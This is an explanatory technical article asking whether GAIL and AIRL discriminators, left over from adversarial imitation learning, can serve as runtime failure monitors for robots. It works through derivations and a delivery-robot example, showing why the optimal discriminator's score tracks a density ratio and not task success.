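# What the discriminators of adversarial imitation learning measure when used as behaviour monitors

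## How adversarial imitation works and what a monitor must do

Adversarial imitation learning trains a machine to act by example. Engineers record an expert doing a task, let a learning system attempt the same task, and train a classifier, called the discriminator, to distinguish the two sets of behaviour. The learning system earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Roboticists like the method because demonstrating a good movement is often easier than writing a formula for one; *PDM* (2026), for instance, uses it for legged robots. After training, engineers deploy the learned controller and no longer need the discriminator. Because the discriminator can still score any action in any situation, people have tried using it as a runtime monitor, but whether that works depends on what the score measures. A runtime monitor scores behaviour as it happens and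 raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

### A delivery robot and its demonstrations

A small wheeled robot carries parcels along the corridors of an office building. Its state at each moment consists of its position, its speed, and the distances to nearby walls and people. Its action is a pair of wheel speeds. A policy is the rule that picks actions, written π(a|s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. Demonstrations are recordings of someone doing the job well. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a common way to get them, in which a person steers the robot with a joystick while a computer stores each state and the action taken. A scripted controller or an already trained policy can replace the person.

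The simplest way to use such recordings is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to predict the expert's action from the state. It has a known weakness. A small steering error takes the robot somewhere the demonstrator never went, and the next error there is likely to be larger. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed matching the expert's whole pattern of behaviour instead. The method goes by the initials GAIL, and the pattern it matches is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair:

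$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The discount factor γ is just below 1 and makes later steps count for less. The values for all pairs sum to 1/(1−γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99, so multiplying them by 1−γ gives a probability distribution. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) instead averages over the steps of a finite run, so the start of each delivery gets no extra weight.

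If "approaching a doorway, slowing down" makes up 4% of the demonstrator's steps and 1% of the robot's, the density ratio is the first share divided by the second, or 4. The robot either reaches doorways too rarely or slows down at them too rarely. Each entry in the occupancy measure is the product of these two frequencies, so you can't tell from a single entry which is true. The full set of entries does determine the policy. Ho and Ermon rely on an earlier result that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a robot that matched all of the demonstrator's entries would be following the demonstrator's policy.

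### The training loop

GAIL never computes these shares directly. It gets at the difference between them through a classifier, in a cycle of four steps.

The robot first makes some deliveries under its current policy, however bad, and the computer stores the state-action pairs. These are the negative examples.

The discriminator is a neural network that takes in one state-action pair and returns a number D between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is −log D for an expert pair and −log(1−D) for a policy pair. When D = 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for an expert pair and 2.30 for a policy pair, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. A discriminator that always returned 0.5 would have an average loss of 0.69, the same as pure guessing. A loss near 0.69 is normal in adversarial training and doesn't guarantee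 that the policy performs well, even though it suggests that the policy has become hard to tell from the expert. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark built on a table-top ball game, GAIL trained stably with a discriminator loss of about 0.68 and an accuracy of 55–60%, but the resulting player mostly drifted passively towards the centre and did barely better than behavioural cloning.

The third step turns D into a reward. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a study of more than 500,000 trained agents, compared several ways of doing this, three of which look like this in numbers:

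| D | −log(1−D), used in GAIL | log D − log(1−D), the logit | log D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 2.20 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.00 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.20 | −2.30 |

The logit is also the reward in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a variant designed to let a reward function be recovered from the discriminator. All three columns rise with D, so they rank single steps identically, but their totals over a delivery behave quite differently. The GAIL reward is always positive, so the robot collects more of it by staying out longer, whereas log D is always negative and favours ending early. Where episodes varied in length and longer ones were usually better, Orsini and colleagues found that the GAIL reward did much better than the others until they corrected for this length effect. They suspected that much of the learning came from the sign of the reward, and less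 of it from imitation. A good policy is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator used to train it scores individual steps sensibly.

Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, which keeps each change small. The update raises the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the delivery, and it is the only step in the loop that accounts for later consequences. The discriminator grades only the current state-action pair, so a tidy turn into a dead-end corridor can get a good grade.

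The cycle then repeats with new behaviour from the updated policy. An example in the documentation of imitation, a widely used software library, uses eight discriminator updates per round. By default, the library trains the discriminator on only the most recent batch of policy behaviour. By the end, the discriminator has therefore been trained against a series of different policies. On the harder simulated tasks that Ho and Ermon tried, the policies almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. These figures measure the policy's performance under the tasks' own cost functions, not the quality of the discriminator.

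### Which way the labels run

From here on, 1 means expert and 0 means policy, so a high score marks expert-like behaviour. Papers differ on this convention. Ho and Ermon's D is high for the policy, and they use log D as a cost to minimise. Orsini and colleagues define D as the probability of "expert" and warn in a footnote that some earlier papers, including the GAIL paper, do the opposite. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) also labels reference motions 1 and the policy's motions 0. *RoboStriker* (2026), on humanoid boxing, uses +1 and −1 with a squared-error loss, so its output is not a probability and the logit formula does not apply.

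Reading the formula is not always enough either. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (Ablett, Marić and Kelly, 2020), which uses a discriminator to predict failures, prints essentially the same expression as Ho and Ermon but minimises it over the discriminator where they maximise it, which reverses the meaning of D. If the score is read the wrong way round, the monitor will raise an alarm when the delivery robot drives like the expert. Taking 1−D, or changing the sign of the logit, converts a reversed score. The safest check is to score some demonstrations and some clumsy early runs of the policy and see which come out higher.

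### Why the leftover discriminator is tempting

The discriminator needs no extra training to serve as a monitor, because it is already trained along with the policy. Scoring a step takes one pass through a network, and the imitation library keeps the trained reward network available afterwards.

The discriminator also needs no labelled failures, which are hard to collect, because it gets its bad examples automatically from the policy's own clumsy attempts. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows a single policy failing in half a dozen ways at placing a square on a peg: the square slipped out early, slipped out late, landed at one of several tilts, or never left the table. The paper mentions an earlier project that gathered about 2,000 robot trajectories to train a failure classifier. Staging that many collisions between a delivery robot and office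 workers would be dangerous.

Similar reuse occurs outside robotics. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one reward learned from demonstrations to train a language model, rerank its answers and locate errors token by token.

Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, come closest to making a discriminator measure safety. Control engineers use barrier functions, which are positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, to limit how fast a system may approach the boundary between them. Separating safe from unsafe resembles separating expert from learner, so Vishwakarma and colleagues ask whether one function could do both. To train it, they treat all expert data as safe and all learner data as unsafe, which they call a simplifying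 assumption. They also build the barrier condition into the discriminator. An ordinary GAIL discriminator has no such structure, so anyone who reads safety off its score relies on the assumption alone. That assumption gets worse as the policy improves, because the robot's deliveries are still labelled unsafe even when they are flawless.

### What a runtime monitor must deliver

Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, defines a monitoring system as one that flags output that fails to meet expectations, and adds that people have to supply those expectations from outside. A model of normal behaviour describes what usually happens, but data on normal behaviour may not show what ought to happen.

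In *Progress Probes $P^2$*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that, at each time t, takes in everything observed so far and returns a score, which is larger for behaviour further from success. The alarm goes off the first time the score exceeds a threshold δ. A discriminator score is lower for behaviour further from success, so its alarm would go off when the score falls too low. The aim is to minimise both the share of successful runs that set off an alarm at any point and the average time to an alarm on failed runs. That average covers only the failures that the monitor catches, so a monitor that caught one failure in twenty, very early, could do well on both measures. *ReAP* (2026) addresses this with a combined measure that also penalises missed failures.

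When a monitor produces a score at every step, it is important to count false alarms per run rather than per step. If each step of a good delivery had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a 300-step delivery would trigger at least one 95% of the time. Real scores are correlated from step to step, so the true figure would be lower, but a threshold that looks strict for single steps can still produce too many false alarms per run to be useful. Harmless novelty, such as a new carpet, is often the cause. *Rewind-IL* (2026) reports that existing monitors over-trigger when the inputs drift in benign ways, and *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) adds a second stage solely to discard anomalies that do not threaten the task.

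How early a monitor must raise an alarm depends on the damage the failure would cause. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) distinguishes detecting failures as they occur from predicting them beforehand, and its monitor, Sentinel, is designed only for detection. Detection is enough when a robot gets stuck behind a door, but preventing a fall down a staircase requires prediction.

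The monitor must also respond to failures that nobody foresaw, which is the hardest requirement to test. Sentinel checks for two kinds of failure, erratic actions and consistent actions that make no progress, and its designers concede that these may not cover everything. Adding detectors covers more kinds of failure but risks more false alarms. Xu and colleagues similarly warn that a classifier trained on a particular set of failures may miss other kinds. They want a score that needs no failure data, runs fast, and leaves a gap between successful and failed runs. A discriminator left over from training meets the first two requirements by construction, but the gap has to be demonstrated.

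### Measuring the gap

The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen good case scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 50%. If three successful deliveries score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two failed ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the success scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so D and its logit give the same AUROC on single steps. Reversing the label convention would turn the 83% into 17%.

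An AUROC depends on the cases used to calculate it. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate one per episode, using the highest alarm score in each run, and another per state, for which they marked by hand the moment each failed run went wrong. The choice of test tasks can matter more. In their comparison, a score designed by Xu and colleagues reached a per-episode AUROC of 90% on familiar tasks and 63% on tasks left out of its training. Because an AUROC does not set an alarm threshold, Bhardwaj and colleagues also report how many failures each monitor catches when 5% of good runs set off a false alarm.

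Calibration error measures something else: whether a score can be read as a probability. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) sets out the standard calculation, which sorts cases into bins by predicted probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin. If deliveries that score around 0.8 succeed half the time, that bin contributes a gap of 0.3. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the definition for a yes-or-no outcome Y and a score Z as

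$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z] - Z\,|\,\big]$$

and cautions that opposite errors inside one bin can cancel out and disappear. The definition requires someone to say what Y is. During training, Y is "this pair came from the expert". For a safety monitor it would be something like "this delivery will succeed", and a score can be well calibrated for the first and far off for the second.

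### Three readings of the score

Suppose the robot's score drops sharply halfway down a corridor. A safety engineer hopes that the score tracks task success, in which case the drop means the delivery is heading for failure.

The score could instead track resemblance to the demonstrations. A low score would then mean that the robot is doing something the demonstrator did not do, which may or may not be a problem. Steering around a puddle that was absent from the recordings would lower the score even though it protected the parcel, while driving to the wrong office in the demonstrator's style would keep the score high. Geiger and Straehle, who train imitators of highway drivers, use one cost function for departing from the demonstrator and another for unsafe states.

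The drop could also be an artefact of training. The demonstrator's joystick may have limited the wheel speeds to a narrower range than the policy uses, and a classifier can use that difference to tell the two apart without any information about parcels, doors or people. *KlaskTron-IL* raises this possibility about its own discriminator, which may have separated expert from policy by the size of the actions alone.

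Ordinary training data cannot show whether the discriminator measures task success, resemblance to the demonstrations, or quirks of the joystick. The demonstrations have all three properties and an early policy has none, so high accuracy at telling them apart fits each explanation equally well. Only cases that have some of these properties but not others can show which explanation is right.

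## Working out what a perfectly trained score would measure

Part of what a discriminator measures can be derived mathematically before testing a real one. With unlimited data, a network that could represent any function, and enough training time to minimise the loss, its score would follow an exact formula. Real discriminators fall short of that formula, but more data and better engineering won't fix any weakness in the formula itself.

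### The optimal discriminator

Take one state-action pair, such as "approaching a doorway, slowing down". Let ρ_E be its share of the expert's steps and ρ_π its share of the policy's steps, with both occupancy measures scaled to add up to 1. If the discriminator gives this pair the score D, the pair adds the following amount to the expected loss:

$$L(D) = -\rho_E \log D - \rho_\pi \log(1-D)$$

A fully flexible network can set D for this pair without changing the score of any other, so the best discriminator minimises L separately at every pair. The derivative of L is −ρ_E/D + ρ_π/(1−D). It equals zero when ρ_E(1−D) = ρ_πD, which gives

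$$D^* = \frac{\rho_E}{\rho_E + \rho_\pi}$$

L is convex, so this is its minimum. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) takes the same steps for generative adversarial networks, the image generators on which Ho and Ermon modelled GAIL. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, repeat them for imitation. Dividing D* by 1−D* cancels the denominator and leaves ρ_E/ρ_π, so the logit of a perfect discriminator is the log density ratio:

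$$\log D^* - \log(1-D^*) = \log\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi}$$

The logit is 0 for a pair that both sides produce equally often, 1.39 (the logarithm of 4) for one that the expert produces four times as often, and −1.39 for one that the expert produces a quarter as often. The formula has no terms for parcels, collisions or destinations.

With d(s) for the share of time spent in a state, the logit splits in two:

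$$\log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)} = \log\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)} + \log\frac{\pi_E(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

The first term compares how often the robot and the demonstrator visit the place, and the second compares what they do there. A low score can come entirely from the first term, even when the robot does exactly what the demonstrator would have done there.

### Four behaviours and their scores

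Suppose the delivery route crosses a courtyard with a flower bed, and sort every step into one of four behaviours.

| Behaviour | Expert's share | Policy's share | Density ratio | D | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cautious hesitation | 0.0799 | 0.0199 | 4.02 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| Correct detour | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| Driving over the flower bed | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

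The only damaging act scores the same as the usual route, and the correct detour scores worst. Builders may have blocked the corridors four times as often while the robot was training as while the demonstrator was driving. In that case, the detour would score 0.2 even if the robot took every detour just as the demonstrator would have.

An alarm set at 0.3 would go off only for correct detours. Raising the threshold to just above 0.5 would catch the flower bed, but also the usual route and the detours, so the alarm would sound on 98% of the robot's steps. With the flower bed as the only bad case and the robot's other steps as the good ones, the AUROC is 47%, slightly worse than guessing, even though the discriminator has no estimation error. A good step scores the same as the flower bed 90% of the time, higher 2% of the time and lower 8% of the time.

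Still, no classifier could tell expert from policy better than this one. The two overlap so heavily that its average loss is 0.674, barely below the 0.693 of random guessing, and it labels only 53% of an evenly mixed sample correctly.

The example depends on the demonstrator having driven over the flower bed too. If only the robot drove over it, the ratio and the score would both be 0, and the monitor would catch every case. So a perfect discriminator can detect failures that only the policy commits, but it is much less useful for detecting failures that the expert also commits.

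### Typicality and task success

The demonstrator followed the usual route 9,000 times as often as they drove over the flower bed, yet the two behaviours have the same score. The score does not measure typicality because the formula divides the expert's frequency by the policy's. The ratio is proportional to typicality only if the policy's frequency is the same for every behaviour, which requires uniformly distributed negative examples.

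If the robot's policy is replaced by a machine that picks each of the four behaviours a quarter of the time, the usual route scores 0.78, hesitation 0.24, the detour 0.07 and the flower bed 0.0004. The scores now rank the behaviours by how often they appear in the demonstrations. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes the general result that, with enough data, a classifier trained against uniform noise correctly finds the regions where normal data are dense. It also notes that this is very inefficient in high dimensions, since the noise has to fill the whole space. A delivery robot with twenty distance readings of ten levels each would have 10²⁰ combinations to cover. In any case, a GAIL policy is nothing like uniform noise, because training pulls it towards the places where the expert spends time.

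Even a perfect measure of typicality would rank the correct detour below hesitation. Inferring task success from either quantity requires also assuming that successful behaviour is what the expert does more often than the policy does, or what the expert does often.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to repair faulty Python programs, alongside a discriminator that learned to tell its repairs from human ones. When the discriminator's score was the only reward, the model learned to make small edits, as human programmers do, but its repairs did not become more accurate. Adding a reward for passing the tests raised accuracy from 50% to 65%. Damani and colleagues point out that if correctness had been easy to learn from the demonstrations, the discriminator would have worked as a correctness checker. Because this discriminator was far from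 perfect, the result illustrates the formula but doesn't test it.

The score also becomes less informative as the policy improves, so the choice of checkpoint is important. Once the policy matches the expert, ρ_π equals ρ_E at every pair and D* is 0.5 everywhere, as *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) notes. Every comparison between a good case and a bad one is then a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 50% whatever counts as a failure.

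### Behaviour that neither side produced

D* is 1 for a pair that only the expert produced and 0 for a pair that only the policy produced. If neither produced the pair, both frequencies are zero and the formula becomes 0/0.

A state-action pair that neither the human nor the robot ever produces adds zero to L(D) whatever D is, so training puts no direct constraint on its score. Suppose that neither has ever driven down the staircase. One discriminator could score doing so 0.99 and another 0.01, even if both agreed on every recorded step and reached the lowest possible loss. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* assumes that both distributions are nonzero everywhere for this reason, and remarks that points never visited in training otherwise "have undefined behavior". *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) likewise states the formula only for points that at least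 one of the two distributions can produce.

A real network will still return a number for the staircase. The number depends on the network's starting weights, its architecture and the scores of similar-looking steps. If early versions of the policy often sped towards the top step and the demonstrator never did, the network may give the plunge itself a low score too. An engineer can test for this in simulation, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it.

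The same problem arises with behaviour that both the demonstrator and the robot can produce, but only rarely. With 2,000 independent steps from each, there is a 67% chance that the flower bed appears in neither set. Its theoretical score of 0.5 would then have no effect on what the network learned. Many of the failures that a safety monitor is meant to catch are either absent from both sources or too rare to appear in the recordings.

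### Unequal numbers of examples

So far the expert and the policy have had equal weight in the loss. In practice a robot can produce new behaviour all night, while the demonstrations stay fixed. Let w_E and w_π be the shares of expert and policy pairs in the training data. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a pair came from the expert as w_Eρ_E/(w_Eρ_E + w_πρ_π), and the logit becomes

$$\log\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi} + \log\frac{w_E}{w_\pi}$$

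*Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) is a statistics paper that uses the same classifier trick, so it can equate D/(1−D) with the density ratio only when the classes are balanced.

With four policy samples for every expert sample, the extra term is −log 4, or −1.39, at every pair. The usual route and the flower bed drop from 0.5 to 0.2, hesitation from 0.8 to 0.5, and the detour from 0.2 to 0.06. The order is unchanged, so the AUROC is too, but a threshold copied from one discriminator to another can fail because of the sampling ratio alone. For example, an alarm that goes off below 0.3 used to go off only for detours, and now goes off on the usual route as well.

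Several remedies exist:

- Ho and Ermon's version of GAIL averages the loss over expert pairs and over policy pairs separately and then adds the two averages, so the sample sizes cancel out. Code that pools everything into one batch and takes a single average has no such protection.
- Damani and colleagues had one human repair and eight model repairs for each faulty program. They drew one of the eight at random to keep the discriminator's batches balanced. Using all eight would have shifted the logit by −2.08.
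- Huk, Steel and Dutta (2025), in *Your copula is a classifier in disguise*, who use classifiers to model the dependence between variables, build the ratio of class sizes into the loss, so that the function they train is the corrected density ratio itself.

A discriminator that someone else has already trained on four-to-one data can be corrected by adding log 4 to every logit, but the correction is exact only if training ran to completion. *Two-sample comparison through additive tree models for density ratios* (2025) demonstrates the problem with two bell curves and sample sizes ranging from 500 against 500 to 100 against 900. The classifier, a deliberately small AdaBoost ensemble, started from log odds of 0 and stayed too close to them, so the estimated density ratios were too high on unbalanced data. Larger ensembles showed less of this effect. In the extreme case, a discriminator still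 at a logit of 0 on four-to-one data would, after the correction, give a density ratio of 4 everywhere, which would mean that the expert does everything four times as often as the policy.

### From scores to rewards

Many training programs log the reward computed from D more conveniently than D itself, so someone building a monitor may end up with a transformed score. The choice of transform goes back to a family of measures called f-divergences, which express how different two distributions are as a single number. Chirra and colleagues define each one by applying a function f to the density ratio and averaging the result over the policy's own steps:

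$$D_f = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi \, f\!\left(\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi}\right)$$

The function f must be convex, with f(1) = 0. When the two distributions match, the ratio is 1 everywhere, so the divergence is zero. Each choice of f penalises mismatches differently and leads to a different reward.

The logit's average over the policy's own behaviour is the negative of the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how surprising the policy's behaviour would be to someone expecting the expert's. A policy that maximises the average logit therefore minimises this divergence. For the four behaviours, the average is −0.083. Hesitation contributes +0.028, the detours contribute −0.111, and the damage to the flower bed contributes nothing. The robot can improve its reward by hesitating more and taking fewer correct detours.

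The table lists the common transforms, where ℓ is the logit. The last two columns give the total reward for an episode in which every step has D = 0.5.

| Reward | Divergence behind it | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| log D | one without a common name | −6.9 | −69.3 |
| −log(1−D) | Jensen–Shannon | 6.9 | 69.3 |
| ℓ | reverse Kullback–Leibler | 0 | 0 |
| D | Vincze–Le Cam | 5 | 50 |
| −ℓe^ℓ | forward Kullback–Leibler | 0 | 0 |

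Damani and colleagues chose D because they multiply the reward by the test result. The product then stays between 0 and 1, and passing the tests never lowers it. With the logit, a correct but unusual repair could get a lower reward than a wrong one.

The first four rewards rank single steps in the same order, but the last one, used in a variant called FAIRL, does not. It rises until the logit reaches −1 and then falls steeply. It gives the detour 0.35, the usual route and the flower bed 0, and hesitation −5.6, which reverses the ranking. This reward encourages the policy to spread out to cover the expert's habits and go slightly beyond them. Anyone using a logged FAIRL reward as a score should recover the logit first.

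### Adding scores up over an episode

A monitor may need one score for a whole delivery. The natural candidate is the sum of the rewards, since the policy maximises that sum, but it can depend on the delivery's length as well as on how expert-like the steps are. Suppose a 10-step delivery and a 100-step delivery both have D = 0.5 at every step, so they are equally expert-like throughout. The shorter delivery scores higher if the reward is log D, the longer one scores higher if it is −log(1−D), and they score the same if it is the logit of D.

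The three scores can rank episodes differently even when the episodes are the same length. Suppose D is 0.9 and then 0.1 in one two-step episode, and 0.5 at both steps in another. The log D total is higher for the even episode (−1.39 against −2.41), the −log(1−D) total is higher for the uneven one (2.41 against 1.39), and the logit total is zero for both. Because log D has no lower limit, its total depends heavily on the worst steps, which suits an alarm. −log(1−D) can't fall below zero, so even a disastrous step can't lower its total.

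Summing the logit over a delivery rewards or penalises length unless the logit averages zero. With the four-to-one imbalance described above and equal occupancies, a 10-step delivery would total −13.9 and a 100-step delivery −138.6, so longer deliveries would again be penalised. Averaging over steps avoids this but dilutes short failures. If the logit is −6 for five steps of a 300-step delivery and 0 for the rest, the average is only −0.1.

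These biases matter in training too. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes an expert who goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. A rival policy goes from the first state to the second, returns to the first, and then repeats the expert's path to the goal. A fully trained discriminator scores the move from the first state to the second 0.5, because it makes up half of each side's steps. The final move scores 2/3, and the move back scores 0. With the reward −log(1−D) and a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path earns 1.78 and the loop earns 2.44, even though the discriminator correctly identifies the wasted step.

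Kostrikov and colleagues then fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every pair and trained a policy on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Without using any demonstrations, the policy reached about a third of the expert's performance and beat behavioural cloning, because the constant positive reward was enough to teach the policy to stay upright. As a monitor, that discriminator would have an AUROC of 50% on every possible failure.

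Constant negative rewards can look just as good. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) used small grid worlds in which an agent has to reach a goal. When the reward was log D and the discriminator's output was fixed at 0.5, the agent learned the simpler tasks, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. In worlds where an episode could also end by touching lava or opening the wrong door, policies trained with log D learned worse solutions. A delivery robot trained with this reward could learn to crash, if crashing ended the episode and so stopped the penalties.

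Researchers disagree about how to remove the bias. Kostrikov and colleagues learn a separate reward for the state that follows the end of an episode, so that ending no longer brings a default reward of zero. Jena and colleagues found that this worked poorly when an episode could end in both good and bad ways, and they recommend using the logit as the reward instead. They prove that with an idealised discriminator, which gives a reward of +R for expert actions and −R for all others, neither looping nor quitting early earns more than following the expert's path. Kostrikov and colleagues had already objected that the logit is mostly negative early in training, when the policy is easy to tell from the expert, so agents learn to end episodes early. The proof and the objection can both be true, because a policy early in training can't yet collect the positive rewards the proof depends on.

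Chirra and colleagues avoided deriving a reward from theory and searched for one. A language model proposed new formulas by combining existing ones, and the researchers trained a policy with each candidate and measured how closely its behaviour matched the expert's. After 200 candidates, the best was

$$r(\ell) = 0.5\,\sigma(\ell)\,[\tanh(\ell) + 1]$$

where σ is the function that turns a logit back into D. On the simple video game used for the search, this reward brought the policy's behaviour 20% closer to the expert's than GAIL's reward did, by a measure of distance between distributions, and raised the game score by 12.5%. It also did better on most measures in other games and simulated robots. Chirra and colleagues trace the gain to how it treats poor behaviour. At a logit of −2, typical of near-random actions, GAIL's reward still pays 18% of what it pays at a logit of 0, and the new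 one pays less than 1%.

The new reward makes only a limited difference to a monitor. It rises with the logit, so it orders single steps exactly as D does and gives the flower bed the same score as the usual route. It is 0.25 per step at D = 0.5, so its total still grows with the length of the delivery. The flatness that steadies training is a drawback in an alarm. Steps with logits of −3 and −6 both get a reward of almost zero, although the expert-to-policy ratio is about twenty times smaller for the second. Saving the logits as well as the rewards would preserve this difference for anyone who reuses the discriminator.

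## Choosing among the outputs of an AIRL discriminator

A GAIL discriminator gives a monitor one score per step, as D or its logit. An AIRL discriminator has more parts, each giving a number that measures something different. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed it this way to extract a reward that would still work after the environment changed. GAIL's score can't serve as such a reward because it depends on occupancy measures, which depend on how the training environment responds to actions. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason policies trained on GAIL's reward fail in new environments.

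### How AIRL divides the score

The AIRL discriminator has the form

$$D = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

where s′ is the state that follows the action. The computer already knows π(a|s), the policy's own probability of choosing the action, and fills it in. Training adjusts only g and h. The function g is the candidate reward, and h assigns a number to each state, so that γh(s′) − h(s) is the discounted change in that number over the step. Fu and colleagues also tested a version in which g depends on the action as well as the state.

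Dividing D by 1−D gives e^f/π(a|s), so the logit is f − log π(a|s). Training otherwise follows GAIL, with the logit as the reward. The −log π term rewards the policy for unlikely actions, so maximising the total logit means maximising the total of f plus a bonus for randomness (an entropy bonus).

### What the outputs measure at equilibrium

Training reaches equilibrium when the policy matches the expert and the discriminator can't improve. D is then 0.5 for every pair, which requires e^f to equal the expert's action probability.

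| Output | Value at equilibrium | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.5 | Nothing, since every step scores the same |
| Logit, f − log π | 0 | Nothing, for the same reason |
| f | log π_E(a\|s) | How readily the expert would choose this action here |
| g | True reward plus a constant, under strict conditions | How good the current state is |
| h | Value of the state plus a constant, under the same conditions | How much reward the expert could still collect from here |

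AIRL's theory assumes an expert who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. Let Q(s,a) be the total the expert expects after taking action a in state s, and V(s) the total it expects before choosing an action. The expert's action probability π_E(a|s) is then exp(Q − V), so log π_E equals Q − V, the soft advantage. It measures how good an action is compared with the alternatives in the same state.

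Because of that comparison, f doesn't measure how bad a situation is. Suppose the delivery robot is in a clear corridor, where driving on has a Q of 10 and stopping has a Q of 7.8. The expert drives on 90% of the time, so f for driving on is log 0.9, or −0.105. Now suppose the robot is tipping over the top step of a staircase, where braking has a Q of −50 and steering has a Q of −52.2. The expert brakes 90% of the time, so f for braking is also −0.105. An alarm on f would respond identically to routine driving and to the disaster on the stairs.

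Before equilibrium, f carries some information about the situation. Adding log π to the perfect discriminator's log density ratio gives log π_E(a|s) plus the log of the ratio between how often the expert and the policy visit the state. If the policy tips over the stairs ten times as often as the expert, a sufficiently flexible f gives the braking a score of −2.41 instead of −0.105. The extra term shrinks as the policy learns to avoid the stairs.

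At equilibrium, f equals log π_E, the log of the expert's action probabilities. Behavioural cloning estimates these probabilities more simply, without a discriminator. A threshold on either estimate needs fixed units, because wheel speeds are continuous and π_E is therefore a probability density. Measuring both wheel speeds in centimetres per second instead of metres per second divides the density by 10,000 and lowers f by 9.2 at every step.

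### Potential-based shaping

The term γh(s′) − h(s) comes from an older result about rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards designers can add to help a learner without changing what it should ultimately do. Suppose each state has a number Φ(s), called its potential, and every step earns the additional reward

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

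Ng and colleagues proved that this addition leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any choice of Φ, and that no other kind of addition guarantees this when the environment's transition rules are unknown.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes what can go wrong when a shaping reward is not derived from a potential. Two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and the cyclist rode in circles around its starting point. With a potential, riding away loses as much reward as riding back gains.

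The proof rests on how the potentials change Q. Along a run, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so nearly all of them cancel, and Q(s,a) becomes Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

That protection does not extend to a monitor that checks single steps. For example, a perfect three-step delivery without discounting might have true rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and potentials of 0, 5, 0 and 0 at its four states.

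| Step | True reward | Potential before | Potential after | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby to corridor | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Corridor to lift | 0 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Lift to office | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both reward columns add up to 1, and a policy trained on either would learn the same route. But an alarm set at −3 goes off as the robot leaves the corridor, even though nothing is wrong with the delivery. Shaping can also hide failures. A collision with a true reward of −4 scores 0 if it leads into a state whose potential is 4 higher.

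Switching to totals helps only for runs that end properly. A robot that gets stuck in the corridor until a timeout receives 5 on the first step and 0 afterwards, so its total of 5 beats the successful run's total of 1. Klassen explains that in the undiscounted case, the theorem requires every policy to eventually reach an end state where the potential is zero. A running total in the middle of a delivery has the same weakness, because it includes the potential of the robot's current state.

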